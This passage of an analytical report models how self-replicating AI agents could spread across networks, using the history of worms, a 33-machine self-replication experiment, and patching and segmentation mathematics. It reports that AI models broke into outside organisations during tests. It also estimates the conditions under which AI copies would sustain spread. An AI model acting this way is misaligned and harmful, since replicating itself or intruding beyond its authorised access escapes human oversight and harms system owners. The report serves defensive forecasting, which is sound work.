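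Even the number of infected machines is uncertain. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Internet providers often give a machine a new address when it reconnects, so a long count can include the same machine many times. A count can also be too low, because a whole office may share one address. Slammer's faulty random-number generator hid some of its copies from the monitors, so the count of 75,000 infected machines is a minimum. Slammer's *K* of 7 per minute at 4,000 scans a second implies about 125,000 vulnerable machines. Witty sent so much traffic that it overwhelmed the monitors, and Kumar and colleagues had to correct its measured scanning rates upward.

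These problems make it risky to infer *N* from growth. In Code Red's second outbreak, *K* was only 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues concluded from this that a little under 40% of the vulnerable machines remained. Yet Moore and colleagues counted 77% as many addresses as in July, and their survey found that owners had patched only about a third of the machines by then. The estimate based on growth seems to have been too low by nearly a factor of two, perhaps because something other than *N* had also changed.

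Models of worms that last for years have problems besides a badly measured *K*. *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, 2016) argues that many common assumptions of epidemic models need not hold for sophisticated worms, and it uses a model whose rates change over time.

### The worms nobody studied

We can't use this record to estimate how likely a new worm is to take hold, because it includes only worms that did, and nobody has a count of the failures. If seventeen worms became famous, the success rate would be 85% if people had released twenty, but under 1% if they had released two thousand.

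Code Red is a rare case in which a failed version of a worm can be compared with a successful one. The first version appeared a week before the famous one, exploited the same flaw and had nearly the same code. But its random-number generator always started from the same values, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. It spread slowly and did little damage. The 19 July version fixed the mistake and reached 359,000 addresses in a day. Slammer and Witty also had faulty address generators but spread anyway. Witty's generator could not produce about 10% of internet addresses, which probably protected about 10% of the vulnerable machines.

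Moore and colleagues mention a few other worms between 1988 and 2001 that spread only to a limited extent, including WANK, Ramen and Lion. Even these spread far enough to be named. A worm that stopped spreading at its third machine would probably not appear in the literature.

The famous worms were also far above the threshold for spread. Code Red's *R* was about 43 if an infected machine ran for a day, so under the geometric offspring distribution, the descendants of a single copy would have died out only about 2% of the time. Worms like these probably failed because of a bug or a lack of targets much more often than because of bad luck in the first few generations. An AI replicator with an *R* of 1.5 would be much more likely to die out by chance, and past worms provide almost no evidence about how it would fare.

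### Fewer worms, and different authors

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used Tom Johansmeyer's dataset to review 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. The dataset includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that, according to a public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. It therefore selects for success even more strongly than the technical literature does, and it omits Witty and Mirai.

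| Period | Major worms | Likely authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13 | Mostly individual hackers, one criminal or organised group, four unknown |
| 2005–2008 | 2 (Storm Worm and Conficker) | Criminal groups |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | |
| 2017 | 2 (WannaCry and NotPetya) | North Korea and Russia |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | |

Many of the attributions to individuals are tentative. Halstead and Righetti also distrust the damage figures, some of which come from companies that benefit from high estimates. They still think the decline is real because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time, and there is separate evidence that many early worms infected very large numbers of machines.

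The most likely explanation is that worms became harder to make. Most early worms spread by email, and filters now stop nearly all such emails, while automatic updates close many of the flaws that other worms used. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on powerful US National Security Agency tools leaked in April 2017. WannaCry appeared within a month of the leak, and NotPetya about two and a half months after.

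If difficulty held people back, AI could reverse the trend by making the difficult part easy. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters about that possibility, but only for conventional worms that can't rewrite their own code after release, so their model doesn't cover AI copies. The history of worms is more useful for estimating how often somebody might launch a replicator than how far it would spread.

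### Giving the 13,000 a limit

Saturation should affect AI copies as it affected worms. In the reconstruction of Palisade's 13,000, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 every 45 minutes, which corresponds to a *K* of 0.79 per hour. The logistic model then shows what happens when the number of usable machines is limited:

| Usable machines | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after 24 hours |
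|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 930 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,700 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 13,100 | 994,000 |
| Unlimited | 13,300 | 176 million |

A limit of a million machines makes almost no difference after twelve hours, but by the end of the day it determines nearly the whole result, and a better estimate of the success rate would hardly matter. These figures keep the projection's other assumptions, including that copies find targets instantly. If usable machines are rare and copies have to search for them, *K* will be lower too, as it was for the random-scanning worms.

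At least some AI replicators would probably also persist long after their peak, as worms have. Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners hadn't noticed it or didn't bother to remove it. Code Red kept returning each month, and lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, show it recovering after Code Red II, which had been competing for the same machines, shut down as programmed. Small models on forgotten devices seem the most likely AI copies to last that long.

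### How AI copies differ from worms

Slammer fit in 404 bytes, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 30,000 copies of Slammer every second, but would take more than two and a half hours to carry the weights once. Congestion stopped Slammer's exponential growth when tens of thousands of machines were scanning. AI copies could fill a site's connection with a few simultaneous transfers, unless they used a much smaller model.

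Each attempt also takes an AI agent far longer than it took a worm. Slammer spread even though almost every attempt failed, because it made thousands of attempts a second. An AI agent may need most of an hour for one attempt, so it depends much more on choosing good targets and succeeding when it finds one. Growth can still be similar, since Palisade's simulated copies double every 53 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for Code Red and 76 for Mirai. With a 53-minute doubling time, one copy becomes a thousand in almost nine hours. Unlike with Slammer, people would have time to respond if they noticed early.

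Most of the worms in the table exploited one flaw, or a few that their creators had chosen in advance, so the number of vulnerable machines was set at launch, apart from any that owners later repaired or replaced. Nimda, another worm from 2001, used at least five ways of spreading and stayed active for months. AI agents could spread in even more ways, since those in Palisade's chain exploited a different type of flaw at each hop. For such a replicator, *N* would be the number of machines with any flaw it can exploit. *N* could grow during an outbreak if copies learned to exploit new flaws, much as Mirai's did when people adapted its code. A forecast that treats *N* as fixed could therefore predict a plateau too early.

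Worm copies also stay the same from one generation to the next. In the model of infection trees that Wang and colleagues studied, the average machine in an outbreak of 360,000 machines is about 12 generations from the first. That depth made no difference to Code Red, because its last copies were identical to its first. If AI copies get weaker with each generation, as they may have in Palisade's tests, an outbreak could slow while many usable machines remained, which the logistic model doesn't allow for.

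## Unequal targets

The logistic model treats all usable machines as identical. Real machines differ in how hard they are to break into, whether they can run a model, and how many other machines they can reach. Because of these differences, copies can multiply faster at first but end up on fewer machines. The most detailed measurements come from the 33-machine experiment led by researchers at the University of Toronto.

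### Thirty-three machines for seven days

Guan and colleagues built their network to resemble a company's, with Linux servers and workstations, a few Windows machines, and small connected devices such as a printer and a camera. Five of the 33 machines represented machines with GPUs. The planted flaws were of kinds that real attackers use, including a few disclosed after the model's training. The network was undefended, and every machine could reach every other. The table covers all 15 runs, each of which started with one agent and lasted seven days.

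| Stage | Machines reaching it by day seven (average) | Share of attempts reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 of 33 (95%) | 82% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 of 33 (70%) | 34% |
| Running a new copy | 20.4 of 33 (62%) | 31% |

The last two percentages in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's counts. The 15 runs included 996 attempts, of which 337 gained control. The runs produced about 306 copies, in lines of up to seven generations.

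Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. A run had about 66 attempts, and a rough reconstruction of how many copies were active each day gives 0.8 attempts per copy per day. The earlier examples in which a copy tries 20 machines a day assumed a pace 25 times as fast.

At 0.8 attempts a day and a 31% success rate, a copy produces a new one about every four days if every machine is usable. If only one machine in fifty were usable, and the copy spent a full attempt on each machine, producing a new one would take about 200 days. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the worm could find sparse targets in a mostly secure network.

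Early growth was roughly linear, probably partly because the copies in each run shared a pool of GPUs that could answer about ten requests at a time, however many copies there were. That may have capped the total number of attempts, much as network bandwidth capped Slammer's scanning. The copies also tended to take the easy machines first, so their success rate fell as their numbers rose. Duplicated effort is a less likely explanation, because each agent reserved a target before attacking it.

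### What the 44% measures

The paper gives a 44% success rate "over all attempts" for exploitation, meaning gaining administrator control. The phrase "over all attempts" seems to be wrong. In the paper's flow diagram, attempts that fail to identify the flaw drop out before exploitation begins, and a companion chart defines the exploitation rate as the share that gain control after identifying the flaw.

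The counts suggest that the 44% applies only to attempts that identified the flaw. If 44% of all 996 attempts had gained control, there would be about 438 successes, but the paper lists 337. If 82% identified the flaw and 44% of those gained control, there would be about 359, which is much closer. A forecaster estimating the chance that a new attempt gains control should therefore use about 34% (337 of 996).

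Another headline figure contains a similar slip. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but it exploited 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines whose flaw the worm had identified.

### Averages over attempts and over machines

Even 34% isn't the right figure for every purpose. The paper also lists a success rate for each machine, and those rates average 48%. (Many of them are slightly higher than the counts printed beside them imply. Dividing the counts gives an average of 45%.)

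The two averages differ because most of the attempts were on the hard machines. Suppose copies succeed in 80% of attempts on one machine and 10% on another, and keep trying until they have both. The first takes 1.25 attempts on average and the second takes 10. That makes two successes in 11.25 attempts, or 18%, although the average of the two machines' success rates is 45%.

In Toronto, the five hardest machines accounted for 27% of the attempts but 4% of the successes, while the ten easiest accounted for 18% of the attempts and 42% of the successes.

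The average over machines is the better guide early in an outbreak, when most targets are new to the copies, and the average over attempts is better once copies are mostly retrying machines where they have already failed. A forecast that uses one rate throughout will probably be too low at the start or too high at the end.

With 33 targets and several attempts at each, we can also estimate how unequal the machines were. A beta distribution with α of about 1.1 and β of about 1.4 matches the average and spread of the success rates, after allowing for chance variation. With these values, the first attempt on a machine gains control 44% of the time. The second has a 31% chance if the first failed, and the tenth has a 10% chance if the first nine failed. The machines were less unequal than in the earlier illustration, where α was 0.2 and β was 0.8. But machines in a real network probably vary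 much more than these, because the researchers chose the flaws and every machine had one.

### Hosts that run a model and hosts that only relay

Here, a model host is a machine where the worm runs its own language model, and a relay is a copy of the worm that depends on a model running elsewhere.

In the main runs, no copy had to install a model, because every copy used the shared pool for all its reasoning. In the separate test on the five GPU machines, the agent started with administrator access and set up a model host in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%, 95% interval 51% to 82%) and at least a relay in 30 (93.8%). Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to the difficulty of setting up the model's software, and expect better tooling to close much of it.

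Epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix to handle different kinds of host. It works like the matrix used earlier for Opus and Qwen, but each entry counts new hosts over a host's whole life instead of per round, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue is *R*.

For example, suppose a model host makes ten attempts before removal in a network like Toronto's. At 34% per attempt, it gains control of 3.4 machines, about 0.52 of them with GPUs. It gets its own model running on 69% of those, which gives 0.35 new model hosts. The remaining machines give 2.83 relays, including a few GPU machines where the model failed to start. If a relay makes a fraction *f* as many attempts as a model host, the matrix is:

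| | From each model host | From each relay |
|---|---|---|
| New model hosts | 0.35 | 0.35*f* |
| New relays | 2.83 | 2.83*f* |

The second column is a multiple of the first, so the largest eigenvalue is the sum of the diagonal:

*R* = 0.35 + 2.83*f*

If relays make as many attempts as model hosts, *R* is 3.2. If relays make no attempts, *R* is 0.35 and the spread dies out. *R* reaches 1 when relays make about 23% as many attempts as model hosts.

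The amount of reasoning the model hosts can supply limits how active the relays can be. In this example there are eight relays for every model host, and all nine need the same model. In the Toronto pool, one type of GPU could handle about six requests at once and the other about three. If every active agent takes up one of those request slots, *R* is 2.1 with a GPU that serves six agents and 1.1 with one that serves three.

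In that case, *R* is limited by how often copies find GPUs. With six agents per GPU, *R* can reach 1 only if at least 7% of the machines attacked have a suitable GPU, or 14% with three agents per GPU. In the Toronto network, 15% of machines had one. This calculation also assumes that relays can switch to another model host if theirs disappears. If they can't, removing one GPU server also disables its relays, and *R* is lower.

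### Fifteen TV boxes as one host

Cheap household devices are far more common than GPU servers, but it takes many of them to run a useful model. Zhou and Freeman's study at Anthropic used 15 Android TV boxes that each cost $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The researchers set up the model on them by hand, with each box handling two of its layers.

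At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 boxes together produce about 34,000 tokens a day. To double in three days, in line with what Zhou and Freeman expect, they would have to take over 15 more boxes using about 100,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 for each new box. That is very little for an agent that has to find a device, break in and fix whatever goes wrong. Doubling in days therefore seems more plausible for smaller models, or for devices that can hold a whole model.

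In the study's copying test, GLM-5.2 worked from a separate server to install a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on eight cloud machines that emulated Android devices. 量子位 reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Dispute Index notes that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2 itself. The machines were therefore closer to relays than to model hosts, since the model that could direct the whole process ran elsewhere. The test shows that a capable model can spread a weaker one across very open devices, but its results can't be used to estimate *R* for self-contained copies.

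Models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the simplified sequence, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Small models still struggled to combine the steps. Letting a 9-billion-parameter model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, 量子位 reports, because the model couldn't formulate useful questions.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-contained replicators may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. If the forecast is right, devices that could only serve as relays would be able to host models, which could raise *R* sharply even if the number of vulnerable devices stayed the same. But a small model that matches GLM-5.2 on a fast server might still run too slowly on a TV box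 to spread before someone unplugs the box.

### Counting usable machines

The number of machines that copies could use is the number that exist, multiplied by the share that copies can reach and the share of those with a flaw they can exploit. For GPU servers, only the first figure is reasonably well known. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory to run the worm's model on a single chip. They base this on about $472 billion of data-centre revenue and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and the true number may be lower because some of the revenue came from networking equipment.

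A server often holds eight GPUs, so 16 million chips would mean about 2 million servers. The table shows how the number of usable servers depends on two unknown shares, using invented values for both. The last column shows the result of putting each number of usable servers into the logistic version of Palisade's 13,000-copy projection.

| Share reachable | Share of those with an exploitable flaw | Usable servers | Copies after 12 hours |
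|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 200 | 197 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 10% | 20,000 | 8,000 |

All three rows fit the estimate of GPU shipments, but they differ a hundredfold in how many machines could ever host a copy.

Rare targets are also hard to find. Even 20,000 servers would occupy only one internet address in about 215,000. In the earlier example with ten-second checks and a ten-day life, *R* fell below 1 when fewer than one machine in 28,000 was usable. A replicator that looked for GPU servers at random would therefore probably die out, but one that got into an organisation with many of them might not.

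Cheap devices are much easier to find. According to 量子位, the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, controlled more than 2 million devices at its peak, most of them cheap Android TV boxes and routers. This gives a rough minimum for how many such devices were exploitable at the time, though not for how many still are. In groups of 15, 2 million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. 量子位 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as forty H100 GPUs. At the speed measured on the 15 boxes, the combined output would be about 52,000 tokens a second.

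If each of the 2 million devices had its own public internet address, one address in about 2,150 would lead to a usable device. This assumption favors the replicator, because many home devices share an address or sit behind a router. With the same ten-second checks and ten-day life, a success rate of 33% and 72 minutes per attack, *R* would be about 11. If each attack took three days because the model ran slowly, *R* would be about 1. Computing power would therefore limit a replicator on TV boxes, rather than the shortage of targets it would face on GPU servers.

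### Targets that nobody built for a test

AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody had prepared for them. Common Dreams reported that three models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during the Anthropic tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It also reported that an OpenAI model had broken into two companies. Axios notes that Anthropic was testing its models without the extra safeguards it adds to the public versions.

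These incidents are evidence that agents can succeed outside prepared environments. They are much less useful for estimating the usable share, because that requires knowing how many systems the models tried and failed to enter. We know about these incidents because the models got in, so they are a biased sample, as the famous worms are. The models also may not have been able to install anything on the systems they entered, and most servers can't run a large model.

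Researchers could best measure the usable share by drawing a random sample of real machines, with their owners' permission, and counting how many an agent could break into and use. If the agent succeeded on 10 of 1,000 machines, the 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even a sample of this size would reduce a hundredfold uncertainty to less than fourfold, at least for the kind of machine sampled. Researchers could also record how many tries each machine took, which would show how much harder some machines were to break into and use than others.

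### Easy machines fall first

Inequality between targets reduces reach even if *R* stays the same. To see why, let *z* be the share of usable machines that ever host a copy, and suppose that the number of machines is large, that every copy is eventually removed and that a cleaned machine can't host another. If all machines are equally susceptible, each can expect *Rz* successful attacks over the whole outbreak, and the chance that it escapes them all is e^(−*Rz*). The share that escapes is also 1 − *z*, so

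1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*)

For an *R* of 2, this gives a reach of 80%, provided the spread takes hold at all.

Now let susceptibility vary. A machine with twice the average susceptibility can expect 2*Rz* successful attacks, and one with half the average can expect 0.5*Rz*. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, where many machines are well below average and a few are far above it, the average chance of escape becomes 1/(1 + *Rz*). The equation then has a simple solution:

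*z* = 1 − 1/*R*

For an *R* of 2, the reach falls to 50%.

| *R* | Reach if machines are equally susceptible | Reach if susceptibility is exponentially distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

Copies soon occupy the most susceptible machines, leaving the harder ones for later copies. Later copies therefore produce fewer successors than the number of remaining machines would suggest. This doesn't show up in an early estimate of *R*, because growth starts at the same rate in both columns.

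The Toronto machines varied less in difficulty than an exponential distribution would imply. With about as much variation as their success rates showed, an *R* of 2 would give a reach of roughly two thirds. Such variation protects the hard machines only if something stops the copies before they have had enough tries. In the experiment, nobody removed the copies, so they could keep trying. They got into even the two hardest machines once each, though about 50 other attempts on each failed.

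### Dividing the network

Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case because every machine could reach every other. They expect that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them, would substantially limit how far the worm spreads.

*R* can be a misleading measure of how well segmentation works. If copies spend all their attempts on machines in their own segment, the average number of successors may at first be as high as in an undivided network. The spread stops because the segment runs out of machines. A more useful measure is a reproduction number for segments, which is how many other segments one affected segment affects.

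Suppose a company has 1,000 machines in 50 segments of 20, and that copies entering a segment usually end up on 16 of its machines. If each copy has a 5% chance of starting a copy in another segment, each affected segment spreads to 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 others on average. An outbreak that starts in one segment would then reach five segments on average, or about 80 machines. If the chance is 10%, each affected segment spreads to 1.6 others on average, and the outbreak could reach most of the company.

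The boundary between those outcomes is a crossing rate of about 6%. Smaller segments raise this threshold. With ten machines per segment and eight of them affected, the spread becomes self-sustaining only if each copy crosses more than 12.5% of the time.

Crossings between network segments may not be independent, however. In one Toronto run, the researchers accidentally included a file with administrator passwords for the whole network. The copies shared the passwords and spread much faster. The researchers excluded this run from their results. Segmentation would do little to stop a copy that could log in everywhere, so a forecast should allow for a small chance that all the boundaries fail together.

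### Well-connected machines

Some machines can reach far more other machines than average. If they are also easier to reach, copies land on them disproportionately often, which raises *R*.

Let *c* be a machine's connectivity relative to the average. If the chance of hosting a new copy is proportional to *c*, and so is the number of successors a copy there produces, then *R* is the value for equal machines multiplied by the average of *c*². That average equals

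1 + CV²

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of connectivity divided by its mean.

Suppose one machine in ten is ten times as connected as the rest. These machines receive 53% of new copies early in the outbreak, and 1 + CV² is 3.0, which triples *R*. A replicator with an *R* of 0.5 among equally connected machines, where it would certainly die out, has an *R* of 1.5 here.

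The multiplier depends on the same machines being both easy to reach and good at spreading. If the two properties can vary separately, the multiplier becomes 1 plus their correlation times the product of their coefficients of variation. *R* doesn't change if the properties are uncorrelated, and it falls if the best spreaders are the hardest to take over.

In the Toronto network, three machines held passwords that worked on others, and two of those three were among the four hardest to take, with success rates of 2% and 7%. In real networks, well-connected machines could be either easier or harder to take than the rest. A server that many machines connect to is easy to reach by design, but its owner may also protect it better.

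In the next table, one machine in ten is again ten times as connected as the rest. The figures for reach cover only cases where the spread takes hold.

| *R* if machines are equal | Reach if machines are equal | *R* if connectivity varies | Reach if connectivity varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dies out | 1.5 | 15% |
| 1 | Dies out | 3.0 | 36% |
| 2 | 80% | 6.0 | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 9.1 | 78% |

In the first two rows, inequality turns an outbreak that would have died out into one that can spread widely. In the last two, it triples *R*, which would normally speed up early growth, but the copies end up spreading less far. This is because they quickly take nearly all the well-connected machines, and the remaining machines are hard to reach from anywhere.

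A forecaster who saw an *R* of 6 in the first few generations and assumed that all machines were equally well connected would predict spread to more than 99% of usable machines, but the true figure in this example is 61%. Defenders can use this inequality if they know which machines are well connected. Protecting the well-connected tenth would lower *R* from 6.0 to 0.5, compared with 5.4 for a random tenth.

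## Patching

Owners protect their machines largely by patching, or installing updates that remove flaws. In the formula for *R*, patching lowers the usable share *v*, so *R* can fall during an outbreak even if the copies' abilities don't change. The effect depends on how fast owners patch compared with how fast the copies spread, and on how many different flaws the copies can use.

### A worm that needs one flaw

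Suppose that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day, and that the average wait is 1/*μ* days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*μt*), and *R* falls in proportion:

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ e^(−*μt*)

*R* reaches 1 after ln *R*₀/*μ* days, and the number of copies peaks then. If copies reproduce at a steady rate and last *L* days on average, their number grows at a rate of (*R*(*t*) − 1)/*L*. Adding up that growth gives an average peak, for each copy at the start, of

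e^((*R*₀ − 1 − ln *R*₀)/(*μL*))

The table uses an average life of 10 days and assumes that a patch doesn't remove a copy already on the machine.

| *R* at launch | Peak if patching takes 30 days on average | Peak if patching takes 15 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 copies, on day 12 | 1.2 copies, on day 6 |
| 3 | 15 copies, on day 33 | 4 copies, on day 16 |
| 5 | 1,300 copies, on day 48 | 36 copies, on day 24 |
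| 10 | Over 500 million copies, on day 69 | 23,000 copies, on day 35 |

Halving the patch time reduces the peak to its square root, which makes a huge difference to large outbreaks and very little to small ones. (With an *R* of 10 and slow patching, targets would run out long before day 69.)

Several famous worms used flaws that owners could have patched weeks earlier. Code Red's flaw had been public for a month. Microsoft had fixed Conficker's flaw about four weeks before the worm appeared, and WannaCry's two months before. If owners took 30 days on average to patch, a two-month delay would have cut WannaCry's *R* to 14% of its original value. WannaCry still reached about 230,000 systems, so either its *R* would have been enormous without the patch or owners took much longer than 30 days on average.

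The best measurements of patching come from the Code Red worm. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that people had downloaded the patch over a million times by 1 August 2001, when the worm was due to start spreading again. But the survey by Moore and colleagues found that owners had patched only about a third of the vulnerable machines. A message to a network operators' mailing list, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, used early results from a CAIDA survey to predict 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within hours of the restart. The highest count in any ten-minute period was 143,000.

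Patching a third of the machines would have lowered Code Red's *R* from about 43 to 29, still far above the threshold of 1. If owners had patched that third in those 13 days, and then a third of the remaining machines every 13 days, *R* would have taken about four months to fall to 1. This is consistent with Moore and colleagues' conclusion that stopping worms required techniques other than patching. But the same patching would bring an *R* of 1.5 down to 1 in 13 days.

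### The two-factor model

The simple logistic model has no patching in it. Zou and colleagues added two things that might have slowed Code Red, which were the actions of owners and the congestion that the worm caused on the internet. Let *S* be the number of vulnerable machines the worm hasn't reached, *I* the number running it, *J* the number that have ever run it, and *N* the total. Then

d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI* − *mSJ*

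d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − *γI*

*β* = *β*₀(1 − *I*/*N*)^*η*

The term *βSI* represents new infections, and *γI* represents machines that owners clean or disconnect. The term *mSJ* represents patching, which speeds up as more machines catch the worm because more people hear about the worm. The last equation lowers the infection rate *β* as congestion builds up, and *η* sets the strength of this effect. *R* at any moment is *βS*/*γ*.

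With the values that Zou and colleagues chose for Code Red, *R* starts at 16. Solving the equations shows that when the number of active copies peaks, about 39% of machines are running the worm, owners have cleaned 19% and patched 14% before infection, and the remaining 28% are still vulnerable. *R* has dropped to 1 by then because fewer vulnerable machines are left, which cuts it by a factor of 3.6, and because of congestion, which cuts it by a factor of 4.4. If the worm had kept spreading, about three quarters of the machines would eventually have run it, compared with nearly all without patching.

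The model reproduces the fall in scanning during Code Red's last hours on 19 July, which the logistic model can't. Measurements also suggest that owners acted quickly, since more than 150,000 of the 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before the worm's programmed stop at midnight. But some of those had only been rebooted, which removed the worm without fixing the flaw.

The split between patching and congestion is less certain. Zou and colleagues picked the parameter values to match the data, and other combinations might have matched about as well. The choice affects estimates of how many targets were left. Staniford and colleagues thought that by 19:00 UTC the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine that was online, while in the two-factor model the share is about 60%. AI copies that make a few attempts a day would cause much less congestion from scanning, so a forecast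 for them shouldn't assume the same slowdown from congestion.

### How fast owners patch now

The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of those flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 26% figure is based on data from more than 13,000 organisations, CyberScoop reports.

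The security company Qualys, which supplied patching records for Verizon's report, also counts individual cases of a flaw on a machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Owners seemed unlikely to fix about 9% of cases soon. The median time from detecting a case to closing it was nine days. This is consistent with Verizon's figure of 43 days, which seems to measure how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on all its machines. Spread depends on individual machines, so Qualys's figures are more useful for a forecast.

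If the 9% tail is never patched, patching can't push the *R* of a worm that uses one flaw below 9% of its starting value. Patching alone therefore can't stop such a worm if its *R* starts above 11. Code Red's *R* would fall from 43 and level off at about 4.

Attackers have also become faster. The average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that it was −7 days in 2025, which means that exploitation typically began before a patch existed. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. AI may not be the main reason, since Mandiant doesn't see 2025 as the year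 when breaches resulted directly from AI (Kutscher, 2026).

These averages leave out the many flaws that nobody exploited. So does a widely repeated figure from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, that owners were slower than attackers for 88% of flaws. It covers 52 high-profile flaws, all of which attackers had exploited. It is good evidence that defenders are slower than attackers for flaws like these, but weak evidence about the average flaw.

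### When any of several flaws will do

An agent that can exploit many kinds of flaw needs only one of them to be open. Suppose that usable flaws appear on a machine at random at an average rate of *ν* a year, and that each stays open for a mean time of 1/*μ*, now in years, independently of the others. The number open at any moment then settles into a Poisson distribution with mean *ν*/*μ*. The chance that none is open is e^(−*ν*/*μ*), so the share of machines with at least one open flaw is

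1 − e^(−*ν*/*μ*)

For example, with six flaws a year and a mean of 30 days, *ν*/*μ* is 6 × 30/365 = 0.49.

| Mean time a flaw stays open | Share of machines with an open flaw, at six flaws a year |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 63% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 15 days | 22% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 1 day | 1.6% |

Patching now lowers *R* by reducing the level at which this share settles, whereas against a worm that exploits one flaw it lowers *R* steadily over time. Halving the mean time to patch from 30 days to 15 cuts the share by only 44%, because some machines have several open flaws and remain exploitable after their owners patch one.

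The formula requires the mean time to patch, but patching reports usually give the median. A few very slow cases barely affect the median but can account for most of the mean. Suppose that 91% of cases close at a steady rate that leaves 35% of all cases open on day 28, as in Qualys's data, and that the other 9% stay open for a year. The mean is then about 53 days, 33 of which come from the slow 9%. At six flaws a year, 58% of machines would have an open flaw. A forecaster who assumed a steady rate of patching and the nine-day median would get a mean of 13 days and estimate that 19% of machines have an open flaw.

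Some sources confuse means with medians. CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls Verizon's 43-day figure a mean, although Verizon reports it as a median. True means can be much longer. Owners took an average of 266 days to fix the Spring4Shell flaw, according to a summary on Random Chaos of Qualys's data.

We know less about *ν*. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A single machine has only some of its organisation's flaws, but the trend may still be informative. If *ν* rose in proportion to that count, and the mean time a flaw stays open rose in proportion to Verizon's median, then *ν*/*μ* nearly doubled in a year. Starting from 0.49, it would reach 0.96, and the share of machines with an open flaw would rise from 39% to 62%. This could be too pessimistic, because Qualys's median of nine days didn't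 change.

### Neglected machines and shared flaws

Open flaws tend to cluster on machines that nobody maintains, which breaks the independence assumption. If flaws stay open for 10 days on 90% of machines and 210 days on the other 10%, the mean is still 30 days, but the share of machines with an open flaw drops from 39% to 23%, because many of the open flaws are on machines that another flaw already made usable.

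Clustering also makes the remaining machines harder to protect. If every owner patches twice as fast, the share falls from 15% to 8% on the well-kept machines, but only from 97% to 82% on the neglected ones. Owners who neglect patching may also be slow to notice a copy. Copies would then last longest on the machines that are easiest to get into, and *R* would be higher than an estimate based on the average share.

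Flaws can also open on many machines at once, since millions may run the same software. In the extreme case, each of the six yearly flaws affects every machine on the same day. The share of machines with an open flaw still averages 39% over the year, but it jumps to 100% at each disclosure and then declines. A replicator with an average *R* of 0.8 would have an *R* of about 2 on the day of a disclosure. With a ten-day life and a 30-day patch time, the number of copies would grow less than threefold before *R* fell below 1 again, unless another disclosure followed soon. A faster replicator could grow far more in the same period, even if its average *R* were below 1.

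### Flaws disclosed after the model's training

The sooner copies can use a new flaw, the sooner it counts towards *ν*. Guan and colleagues tested this in their Toronto network with three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the 2025 model that drove the worm was trained.

| Software with the flaw | Attempts that gained administrator control |
|---|---|
| Marimo, a programming tool | 13 of 27 (48%) |
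| Linux ("Dirty Frag") | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Linux ("Copy Fail") | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| All three | 41 of 67 (61%) |

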